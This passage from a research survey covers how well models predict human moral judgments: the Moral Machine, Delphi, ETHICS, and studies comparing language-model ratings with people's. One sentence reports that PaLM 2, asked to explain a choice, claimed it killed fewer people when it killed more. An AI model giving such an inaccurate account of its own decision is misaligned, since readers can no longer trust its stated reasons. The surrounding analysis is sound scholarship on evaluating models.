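To find the pattern, the researchers looked for the dilemmas where the theory differed most from the network. It might seem more natural to compare the theory with people's actual answers, but those contain noise. Let *f* be the true tendency to choose an option in a given dilemma, *y* the observed result, and *g* the theory's prediction. If the noise is random with variance σ², then on average

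(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + σ².

Only the first term on the right measures the theory's error. In a very large set of dilemmas, the biggest gaps between *y* and *g* will mostly be due to chance. A network trained on millions of answers smooths out much of this noise, so once its own errors are small enough, the gap between its predictions and the theory's is a better guide to where the theory is wrong.

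In the dilemma with the largest gap between theory and data, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Apparently, 99.4% of the 649 respondents chose to kill the people, whereas the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% was almost certainly an anomaly, and changing the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

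The largest gaps between the theory's predictions and the network's were more informative. They came from dilemmas in which the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing on red, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these, 30% of respondents chose to kill the person, while the network predicted 27% and the theory 70%. The theory included two penalties against saving the person, one because she was crossing illegally and one because saving her required a swerve. Together they outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of the signal or the car's position.

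The researchers then repeated the comparison. The first round had also shown that the theory underestimated people's preference for the young, and they added features for all six character attributes that the Moral Machine varies. In later rounds they added pregnant women, doctors, finer age groups and combinations of features. They stopped when the theory predicted about as well as the network.

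| Model | Accuracy on new decisions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| Plus the six character attributes | 76.0% |
| Plus pregnant women, doctors and finer age groups | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

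The ceiling is the accuracy of always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma. It is below 100% because people disagree, and it is somewhat too high because, unlike the other figures, it is calculated on the same answers that determine the majorities. Random guessing would score 50%, so the final theory achieves 26.8 of the 30.4 percentage points between chance and the ceiling. A model could exceed the ceiling only by using information about the person answering, as Kim and colleagues' model does.

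These figures understate the value of the search, because overall accuracy is an insensitive test of whether a model has captured a particular departure. All the added features together raised accuracy by 1.2 points, although the starting theory had mispredicted the majority's choice in whole families of dilemmas.

Agrawal and colleagues then ran new, preregistered experiments to test three of the patterns they had found. In the first, participants chose whether to save a human or a dog. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult. The rule favouring humans over animals did not fully extend to criminals, for whom the model had needed a separate feature.

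The second experiment tested whether adding an adult to each side changed how participants chose between a child and an old person. In a theory that adds up values, the two adults cancel out. Participants mostly chose as though this were true when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the child was crossing on red, they penalised the child's side more heavily if it included an adult, as if children alone were not to blame. Three of the four differences the researchers had predicted were statistically significant.

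The third pattern appeared when there was no signal to show whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, participants saved the pedestrian at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. If it was heading for a man or an overweight person, they treated the pedestrian almost like someone crossing illegally. All four predicted differences appeared.

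Some of these departures from counting lives are easier to defend than others. Excusing children who cross on red is similar to criminal law, which often holds that children lack the understanding that guilt requires. Giving women and athletes the benefit of the doubt, but not men and overweight people, has no such support. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people decide whom they want to save before judging who is at fault.

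### Did the forced choice create the preferences?

All these models predict choices between two options that each kill someone. Bigman and Gray (2020) objected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine gives people no way to say that cars should ignore sex or age.

In one study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how cars should choose between pairs of groups. Some had to pick which group to save, and their answers closely matched those in the Moral Machine. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those given the extra option chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people rather than fewer, and about 80% chose it when the choice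 was between children and elderly people. In another study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal features.

Awad and colleagues pointed out in their reply that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kinder than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though both describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and for half of the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. But support for equality remained high for personal features, at 92.6% for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status.

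The reply also presented unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine visitors could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common setting for sex and fitness, but not for age, legality, species or numbers. The sliders and the choices clearly conflicted only on social status. People had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but preferred equal treatment when asked directly.

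The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to. Both find that most people, given the chance, want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. They disagree mainly about age, and the slider results do not resolve that disagreement. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own forced choices, which may have kept the final settings close to those choices, even though more than 99% of users moved at least one slider.

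A model can predict very accurately that people will save the executive in the Moral Machine and still be a poor guide to how they want a car to behave, because people answered that question differently. Predicting their Moral Machine choices more accurately would not fix this.

### Language models on the same dilemmas

The models above all learned from Moral Machine answers. A language model receives each dilemma as text and has to answer from whatever it absorbed in training. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave up to 50,000 dilemmas each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2, and asked which was better, "Case 1" or "Case 2". He computed the nine average effects for each model and measured how far they were from the human ones:

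*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²],

where *m* is the model's effect for an attribute and *h* is the human effect. A smaller *D* means closer agreement, but the measure hides the direction of a difference. The human effect for age is 0.49. If a model matches people on the other eight attributes, it gets *D* = 0.5 whether its own age effect is 0.99, a huge exaggeration, or −0.01, no real preference at all.

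Most of these early models preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, as people do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's choices most closely, though GPT-4 favoured humans, larger groups and law-abiding pedestrians more strongly than people did. PaLM 2 matched them least closely and slightly preferred saving the smaller group. When it was asked to explain its choice, the reason it gave was often that the choice would kill fewer people, even when it would kill more.

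Later studies varied the persona given to the model or the language of the dilemmas. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman, a PhD holder or a conservative, and compared the answers with those of real visitors from the same group. For GPT-4o, *D* was 0.852 with no persona, 0.707 for an older person and 1.160 for a progressive. The gap between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive answers was also far larger than the gap between real conservatives and progressives. As a progressive, GPT-4o favoured low-status characters over high-status ones, which none of the human groups did. Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated the dilemmas into more than 100 languages to look for cultural biases.

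The largest comparison is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Distance from human preferences fell with size *S* according to

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

A model ten times larger was thus about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79, and halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase in size. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale (*R*² = 0.50). Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially among the smaller ones. Release date made no detectable difference once the analysis allowed for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to reveal a slow trend. Developers of the proprietary models do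 not publish their models' sizes, so those figures are outside estimates.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, give a reason to doubt such results. They repeated Takemoto's 2024 experiment with Llama 2 and got nearly the same preferences. Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". This changed 53% of the valid answers and reversed most of the model's apparent preferences. With the new labels, Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

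A model that always picks the same label should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg examined how Takemoto's code generated the dilemmas. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group in 6,256 of the dilemmas about numbers and the smaller group in 2,086. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore save the larger group 75% of the time and appear to have an effect of 0.50 for numbers. It would also appear to prefer the old to the young, with an effect of 0.51.

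Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and tested more models. Several of the small models lost most of their preferences, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model tested (70 billion parameters) kept some consistent ones. They then tested four open models on 16 versions of the prompt that differed only in labels, order, punctuation and similar details. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of dilemmas, and the smaller models each did so in at most 1.3%. They did not run this test on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

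This affects how to interpret the scaling law. Takemoto's 2026 paper cites the 2024 paper for its method of generating dilemmas and does not mention correcting the imbalance. If small models often choose by label and large models more often by content, distance from human preferences would fall with size even if large models had learned nothing new about what people value. Some of the trend may therefore reflect larger models reading the dilemmas better rather than agreeing more closely with people's moral judgments. Repeating the 75 evaluations with balanced dilemmas and shuffled labels would show how much.

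Oh and Demberg also looked at dilemmas whose two groups differed in only one character attribute. For each change to the prompt, they counted how often the 70-billion-parameter Llama failed to give the same answer to the original version and to the changed version with each set of labels. Random answers would fail 75% of the time. The model failed 16% of the time for humans against pets and 22% for more against fewer, but 45% for status, 59% for age and fitness, and 70% for sex. Its most consistent preferences were the two that agree with counting human lives, and it was least consistent on the attributes where people depart from that rule. This might be expected for sex and fitness, where people's own preferences are weak, but the preference for the young is among the strongest that people showed in the Moral Machine.

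## What did Delphi learn from 1.7 million moral judgments?

The Moral Machine only asks which of two groups a car should kill. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, launched a website where a system called Delphi would judge almost anything a visitor typed. Delphi takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". A revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reported more than four million queries. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave a peer-reviewed account. By then the underlying model was years out of date, but it is still worth asking whether a huge collection of everyday judgments can teach a model where people depart from ethical theories.

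### How the developers built it

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine four existing datasets:

| Source | Training items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, many of them offensive |
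| ETHICS | 21,000 | Simple scenarios with a clear answer |

Delphi's 1.7 million training items came from a smaller number of separate human judgments, because one rule of thumb could yield several items. For example, the developers' software turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement to accept and a negated one ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") to reject. The developers also rephrased acts as questions, added the surrounding situation or the agent's intention, and varied the punctuation and capitals so that Delphi would still work with carelessly typed input.

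Delphi's 1.7 million moral judgments came from crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) points out that the situations they judged came largely from Reddit. Much of the material comes from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The developers built Delphi from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. They started with UNICORN, a version that some of them had helped to train on questions about common sense. Common sense matters because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. For example, one has to know about electric shocks to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. The developers then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank.

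Delphi originally had three answer formats. In the free-form format, it classifies an act as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a phrase such as "it's understandable". In the yes/no format, it accepts or rejects a statement. For example, it answers "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". The third format compared two acts and picked the more acceptable one. Talat and colleagues noticed that one of the developers' examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", could mean either that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim was holding it.

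The developers call this approach bottom-up because Delphi learns from examples instead of applying principles. They connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to present many moral scenarios to various people and look for patterns in their answers. They say they work this way because AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules when the rules conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings. They add that learning from many people's answers leaves less room for their own values than writing the rules themselves would. Rawls later held that general principles should also correct the patterns, a method that the section "Are the departures mistakes or moral evidence?" discusses.

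The developers' claims became more modest over time. The original preprint called Delphi "the first unified model of descriptive ethics", as quoted in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021). The 2025 paper, whose authors include a philosopher and a cognitive scientist, describes a system trained to predict the moral judgments of participants in the United States. It omits the comparison format, adds GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as baselines, and introduces a version of Delphi that also uses explicit moral rules.

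### How accurate it was

Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers to 1,000 items it had not seen in training. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples in the prompt and 82.8% with some. In the 2025 paper, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%, both without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip language models to predict moral judgments.

The gap between Delphi and the other models probably overstates how much moral knowledge the others lacked. A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points. So few examples can teach a model little about morality, but they can show it what kind of answer the Norm Bank contains. Delphi itself scored 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data (fewer than 2,000 items) and 93.2% after training on all of it. Both figures come from an automatic comparison with the labels of 98,627 items. Most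 of the Norm Bank therefore seems easy for a model that already has some common sense.

Delphi was also good at adjusting its verdict when the developers added context. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. It also judged that mowing the lawn late at night is rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. The developers wrote 259 situations of this kind, and Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate on them than GPT-3. When the added context made people's judgments harsher or milder, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match.

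Delphi reached 89.7% accuracy when trained on a mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library"), compared with 87.1% when trained on simple acts alone, even though the mixed set was only a seventh of the size. This is encouraging for teaching models moral contrasts, which also depend on changing one detail.

Some of Delphi's errors were unlike human ones. In the 2025 paper's example, it classified "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi was also unreliable about other cultures,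 labeling eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean.

To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor and homeless people. With "should have" in place of "have", the figure fell to 0.2%. The first wording can also be read as a claim about how the world is, and some groups are in fact denied these rights.

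### Two attempts at repair

In one attempt to correct such errors, the developers selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct the wrong answers. Delphi+, which was also trained on this data, reduced the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The other version, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's verdicts with rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It collects verdicts on the original description, on paraphrases and on parts of the act, and applies the rules. Verdicts on the original and the paraphrases each have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. It then looks for the set of verdicts with the highest score. A set's score is the total weight of its verdicts, plus one point for every conflicting pair in which at least one verdict is left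 out.

Suppose Delphi classifies an act as neutral but two paraphrases of it as negative, and two rules against killing also give negative verdicts. Delphi's three verdicts are worth 3 points each and the rules' verdicts 1 point each, so keeping all five scores 11. Dropping the neutral verdict loses 3 points but adds 1 for each of the four conflicts it resolves, for a score of 12. Delphi-Hybrid therefore drops it and takes a majority vote among the rest, which gives a negative verdict. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

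Pooling verdicts on paraphrases should reduce departures caused by framing, but choosing rules can mean taking a side on contested departures. Under one rule, a killing is likely to be neutral if the description features protecting life more prominently than killing. The rule applies whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect, so it would push the system towards the same verdict in the switch and footbridge trolley cases, although most people judge the two differently. Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's principles to show that the method works, not to endorse them.

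### Why high accuracy says little about departures

Most acts in the Norm Bank are everyday ones that the main ethical theories agree on. Act utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists can all accept that helping a friend is good and that helping a friend spread fake news is bad. They could also agree about the bear example. A model could therefore predict these judgments correctly without having learned anything about the cases where people depart from a theory.

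Some of the judgments are not about morality. Talat and colleagues mention Delphi's judgment that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice. The developers defend the broad scope of the data by citing research that finds no clear line between moral and social norms. Items like this still raise the accuracy score without testing any ethical theory.

Delphi's developers say that the Norm Bank under-represents trade-offs between good and bad effects, which is where the trolley asymmetry appears. If one item in 200 involved such a trade-off, a model could get every such item wrong and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

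The 2025 paper reports no test on trolley cases or on matched pairs of actions and omissions. Jiang and colleagues mention follow-up work from 2022, in which Fraser and colleagues probed Delphi's knowledge of moral principles and others studied real-life dilemmas. The accuracy figures above do not depend on that work.

Delphi's answer format would also make such a test hard to interpret. Most of the Moral Machine's visitors approved of diverting the trolley in the switch case, and just over half approved of pushing the man in the footbridge case. A system that perfectly predicted the majority verdict would therefore predict approval in both cases and show no trolley asymmetry. In Many Labs 2, where only a minority accepted the push, the same system would predict approval for the switch and disapproval for the push, as if everyone made the distinction. In the story about the tennis player,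 people may well condemn both the recommendation and the silence. The good-or-bad label would then show no omission bias, though the accompanying phrase might still be harsher for the recommendation.

When the developers measured whether Delphi's verdicts were positive or negative, they counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same. This measure would therefore also fail to distinguish someone who thinks the bystander at the switch may divert the trolley from a utilitarian who thinks she must.

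### What the ETHICS dataset adds

The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021), looks like a better source for studying where human judgments depart from ethical theories. It has separate sections for commonsense morality, utilitarianism, deontology, virtue and justice. The Norm Bank takes only short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, so Delphi's main training contained none of the labels that represent particular theories.

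With separate sections, researchers can test whether a model can learn the judgments associated with each theory. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 more training examples for each section and found that it beat T5-11B and UNICORN on all five, with relative gains in accuracy of 2.5% to 100.9%. They take this as evidence that general training on moral judgments transfers to different theories.

The gap between a model's scores on the commonsense and utilitarian sections does not measure how far people depart from utilitarianism, because each scenario has a label from only one section. Measuring a departure requires two answers to the same case, one from people and one from the theory. If a model scores 90% on the commonsense section and 80% on the utilitarian one, the utilitarian items might be harder.

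A researcher could try to fill the gap by training one model on each section and running both on the same new cases. Their mistakes would then look like departures. Imagine a set of cases with yes-or-no answers on which people and utilitarianism always agree. If the commonsense model is right 90% of the time, the utilitarian model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in

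0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

of cases. The researcher would find a departure rate of 26% when the true rate was zero.

The choice of scenarios is a problem too. Talat and colleagues describe them as "clear cut". Such scenarios make the labels more reliable but tend to exclude the cases that divide people. They also say crowdworkers supplied the judgments, so a "utilitarian" label may reflect the workers' own departures from the theory as well as the theory itself. A better dataset would use matched cases, such as the switch and footbridge pair, record the full spread of people's answers, and derive each theory's verdict separately.

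### Can a moral verdict be merely descriptive?

Delphi's developers say it describes people's moral judgments. Talat and colleagues argue that no system of this kind can be merely descriptive. They say training could at best make Delphi's answers match those of the people who labeled the data, at the time they labeled it. That might be useful for studying a population. But Delphi answers "it's wrong" rather than reporting how many people think so, and a moral judgment is a claim about what ought to happen. In their view, a system that produces such judgments creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.

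They add that a good description of public opinion makes a poor ethical standard. A survey should record conflicting views, but a guide to action built from all of them would contradict itself. Averaging the views doesn't help, because there is no independent way to check the result. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be close to the true weight, which anyone can check on a scale. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and majorities have supported discrimination against Roma people and defended slavery. Societies have changed such views through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible for a verdict.

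Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts judgments and does not prescribe moral truths. They do not necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and they write that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They concede that some of their choices involved values. They cite Talat and colleagues for the view that moral disagreement makes such projects hopeless, and respond with evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have a lot in common.

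This last point doesn't answer the main objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed, since everyone could be mistaken. But Talat and colleagues go too far in suggesting that predicting moral judgments is itself normative. "About 80% of American respondents would object to this" is a claim about people, which a survey could check. Delphi's predictions could have taken that form.

The objection is much stronger when someone uses Delphi's verdicts to choose what another system does. Jiang and colleagues had Delphi pick the most morally positive sentences from a story-writing model, and some of the team, working with other researchers, used it to steer agents away from harmful actions in text games. In both cases, Delphi's prediction serves as a standard. The developers also applied their own standards when they decided what counted as a failure. In their human rights test, they counted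 any disagreement with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as bias, whatever the crowdworkers believed. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their remark that being in a hurry "should never be an acceptable condition" for running a red light.

Delphi's developers should therefore treat departures from an ethical theory differently depending on what they want the system to do. If Delphi had learned omission bias from the crowdworkers, reproducing that bias would make it better at predicting their judgments. But an act utilitarian who used Delphi to guide a machine's actions would consider the same answers errors.

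## Does close agreement with human ratings mean that a model predicts the departures?

In 2023 a general-purpose language model with only 16 examples in its prompt outperformed Delphi at predicting people's moral ratings. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 another 464 short scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. In the one set they broke down by age and gender, the correlation was above 0.93 for each group.

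That version of GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but people still cite the result as evidence that language models could stand in for human participants, although Dillion and colleagues called it "just one anecdote" and expected models to do worse on cases with competing intuitions. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Departures from ethical theories also tend to occur where intuitions compete, so a model could do well on most of the 464 scenarios and still get the departures wrong.

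### Why a high correlation says so little

The 0.95 measures level agreement, which is how closely a model's ratings match human ratings across a whole set of cases. To predict a departure, a model usually has to get a contrast right, such as the difference between people's ratings of the switch and footbridge cases. A model can do much better at one than the other, as a made-up example shows. Suppose people rate ten acts from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good). Eight are everyday acts, and both models below match people's ratings of them perfectly.

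| | Eight everyday acts | Switch case | Footbridge case | Contrast | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | |
| Model A | Same as people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Model B | Same as people | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.94 |

Each row of ratings averages zero, so the correlation between the human ratings *h* and the model's ratings *m* is

*r* = Σ*hm* / √(Σ*h*² × Σ*m*²).

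The squares of the human ratings add up to 62, of which the two trolley cases contribute only 2. Model A doesn't distinguish between the two trolley cases, yet its *r* is 60 / √(62 × 60), or 0.98. Model B rates pushing the man above diverting the trolley, the opposite of what people do, and its *r* is still 58 / 62, or 0.94. With 462 everyday acts of the same spread instead of eight, Model B's *r* would be 0.999.

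Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral ratings depend heavily on conspicuous features, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim, which a language model can easily detect. A model that relies on these features might end up like Model A. They are enough to distinguish stealing a parking space from saving a life, but they hardly distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case, since in both someone deliberately does something that kills a person.

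Contrasts therefore need a separate score. The simplest is the model's contrast minus the human contrast, which is −2 for Model A and −4 for Model B. It also helps to report the error of a baseline that always predicts no difference. A model that does no better than this baseline has not learned the contrast, even if its ratings correlate highly with human ratings.

Stretching a model's predictions also leaves their correlation with human ratings unchanged. If a model doubled every human rating, *r* would be exactly 1, but every contrast would be twice as large as it should be. Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work had supplied some of the 464 scenarios, led a study that found a similar pattern in the same GPT-3.5 model and the newer GPT-4o. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), his team compared the models' predictions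 with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the predictions clearly differed from the human ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The models also used very few different scores. One used nine for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. With only nine scores, at least 171 of the 1,770 pairs of situations must be tied, so the model predicts no difference between them. At most six pairs can be tied in the human ratings. The comparison is a little unfair, because averages over hundreds of people rarely tie and many of the differences between them may be trivial. But Ohio State University reports that people judged some of the tied situations very differently.

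### Changing one detail

A more direct test is to change a few words in a scenario and see whether people's and the model's ratings move together. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used. They changed the meaning of each sentence but kept most of its wording, sometimes altering only one letter. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

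Four models rated the same scenarios: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. On the original wording, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's were between 0.97 and 0.99, even higher than in 2023. On the new wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

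The individual scenarios make the reason plain. In the table, each cell gives the average rating before and after the change.

| Original act | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
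| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor gets in | elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to texts with similar wording, whereas people respond to what the words mean.

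These cases are easier than departures, because hardly any ethical theory would treat a neighbor and a mosquito alike. If a model misses a contrast that almost all ethical theories and people accept, there is little reason to trust it on a subtle one where people and theories disagree.

Still, the test has limits. The researchers chose small changes in wording that would matter a great deal to people, so the scenarios aren't a fair sample of moral contrasts. People also disagreed more about the reworded acts, and some may have misread them, since helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" received a favourable rating of 1.76. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, and a stronger model may well notice the changes it missed. Even if newer models don't repeat these failures, the result shows that a correlation of 0.99 with human ratings doesn't establish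 that a model understands moral contrasts.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, came closer to testing departures. In each of their dilemmas, breaking a moral rule would bring some benefit. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. They varied the context by replacing strangers with people close to the agent (such as family), describing suffering vividly (with details like terrified screams), or spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do. They tried to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same.

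If the outcomes are the same, act utilitarianism gives the same verdict in every version, so any shift in people's judgment is a departure from it. The shift in the family version is a contested departure, since many moral theories allow or require partiality towards one's own children. The effect of vivid description looks more like framing. The version that spells out the benefits is the least clear case, because a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life" may tell readers something they had not assumed.

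Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on up to 302 dilemmas, varying the question format and the order of the options so that a preference for one label would not be mistaken for a moral preference. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the context changed, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people shifted too, by 12 points when the beneficiaries were close to them, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefits were explicit. But on average across the models, explicit benefits had the largest effect and closeness the smallest.

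High agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not mean high agreement on these shifts. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict (break the rule, keep it, or no clear preference) in 65% of the original dilemmas, the highest rate among the models the paper gives details for. Its shifts correlated with people's at 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of change. OpenHermes, a much weaker open model, matched only 35% of the original verdicts, but its correlations were 0.52 for explicit benefits and 0.61 for vivid suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched half of the original verdicts, and its correlation for closeness was 0.09.

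The human side of this comparison is thin, however. If the 132 people were divided evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 judged each one. The standard error of the difference between two shares near one half is then

√(0.25/33 + 0.25/33) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points, which is as large as the average shifts themselves. Even a model that got every contrast exactly right would correlate only loosely with such noisy measurements. The ranking of the three changes is also uncertain, since the gap between 12 and 8 points could be chance. Sauter and Schirmer have good evidence that models are sensitive to context and only preliminary evidence about how human that sensitivity is. A survey with several hundred people per version would give a much firmer answer.

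### Rerunning whole experiments

Psychology experiments already compare people who saw different versions of the same material. Several groups have therefore rerun published experiments with language models in place of the participants.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, used the same GPT-3.5 model as Dillion and colleagues. They ran it about 1,000 times on each of 14 experiments from Many Labs 2. In six experiments, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, so the planned analysis was impossible. The six included the footbridge case and Knobe's chairman. Of the eight experiments they could analyse, three reproduced the original finding, compared with four when Many Labs 2 ran them on people.

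Some of the model's failures were extreme, even though it correlated at 0.95 with human moral ratings. People tend to think a student is slightly more likely to be called on in class if she hasn't prepared (*d* = 0.18 in Many Labs 2). The model showed the opposite effect, with a *d* of −2.49. Another experiment tests whether an expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a coat that costs more but is cheap for a coat. The model's effect was in the same direction as people's, but its *d* was 9.25, about 12 times the human value of 0.78.

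Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, reran eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's answers were clearly the closest to people's, but how well the models matched people varied between experiments. Even where the models' answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate the human effects, partly because their answers varied less.

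When ratings vary less, the same difference in average ratings gives a larger Cohen's *d*. Suppose people rate two acts one point apart on average, with a standard deviation of two points, so *d* is 0.5. If a model's average ratings are also one point apart but their standard deviation is only half a point, its *d* is 2. The model has predicted the difference exactly but overstated the standardised effect fourfold. Comparisons of models with people should report the raw difference alongside *d*, so that readers can tell an error in the difference from an error in the spread.

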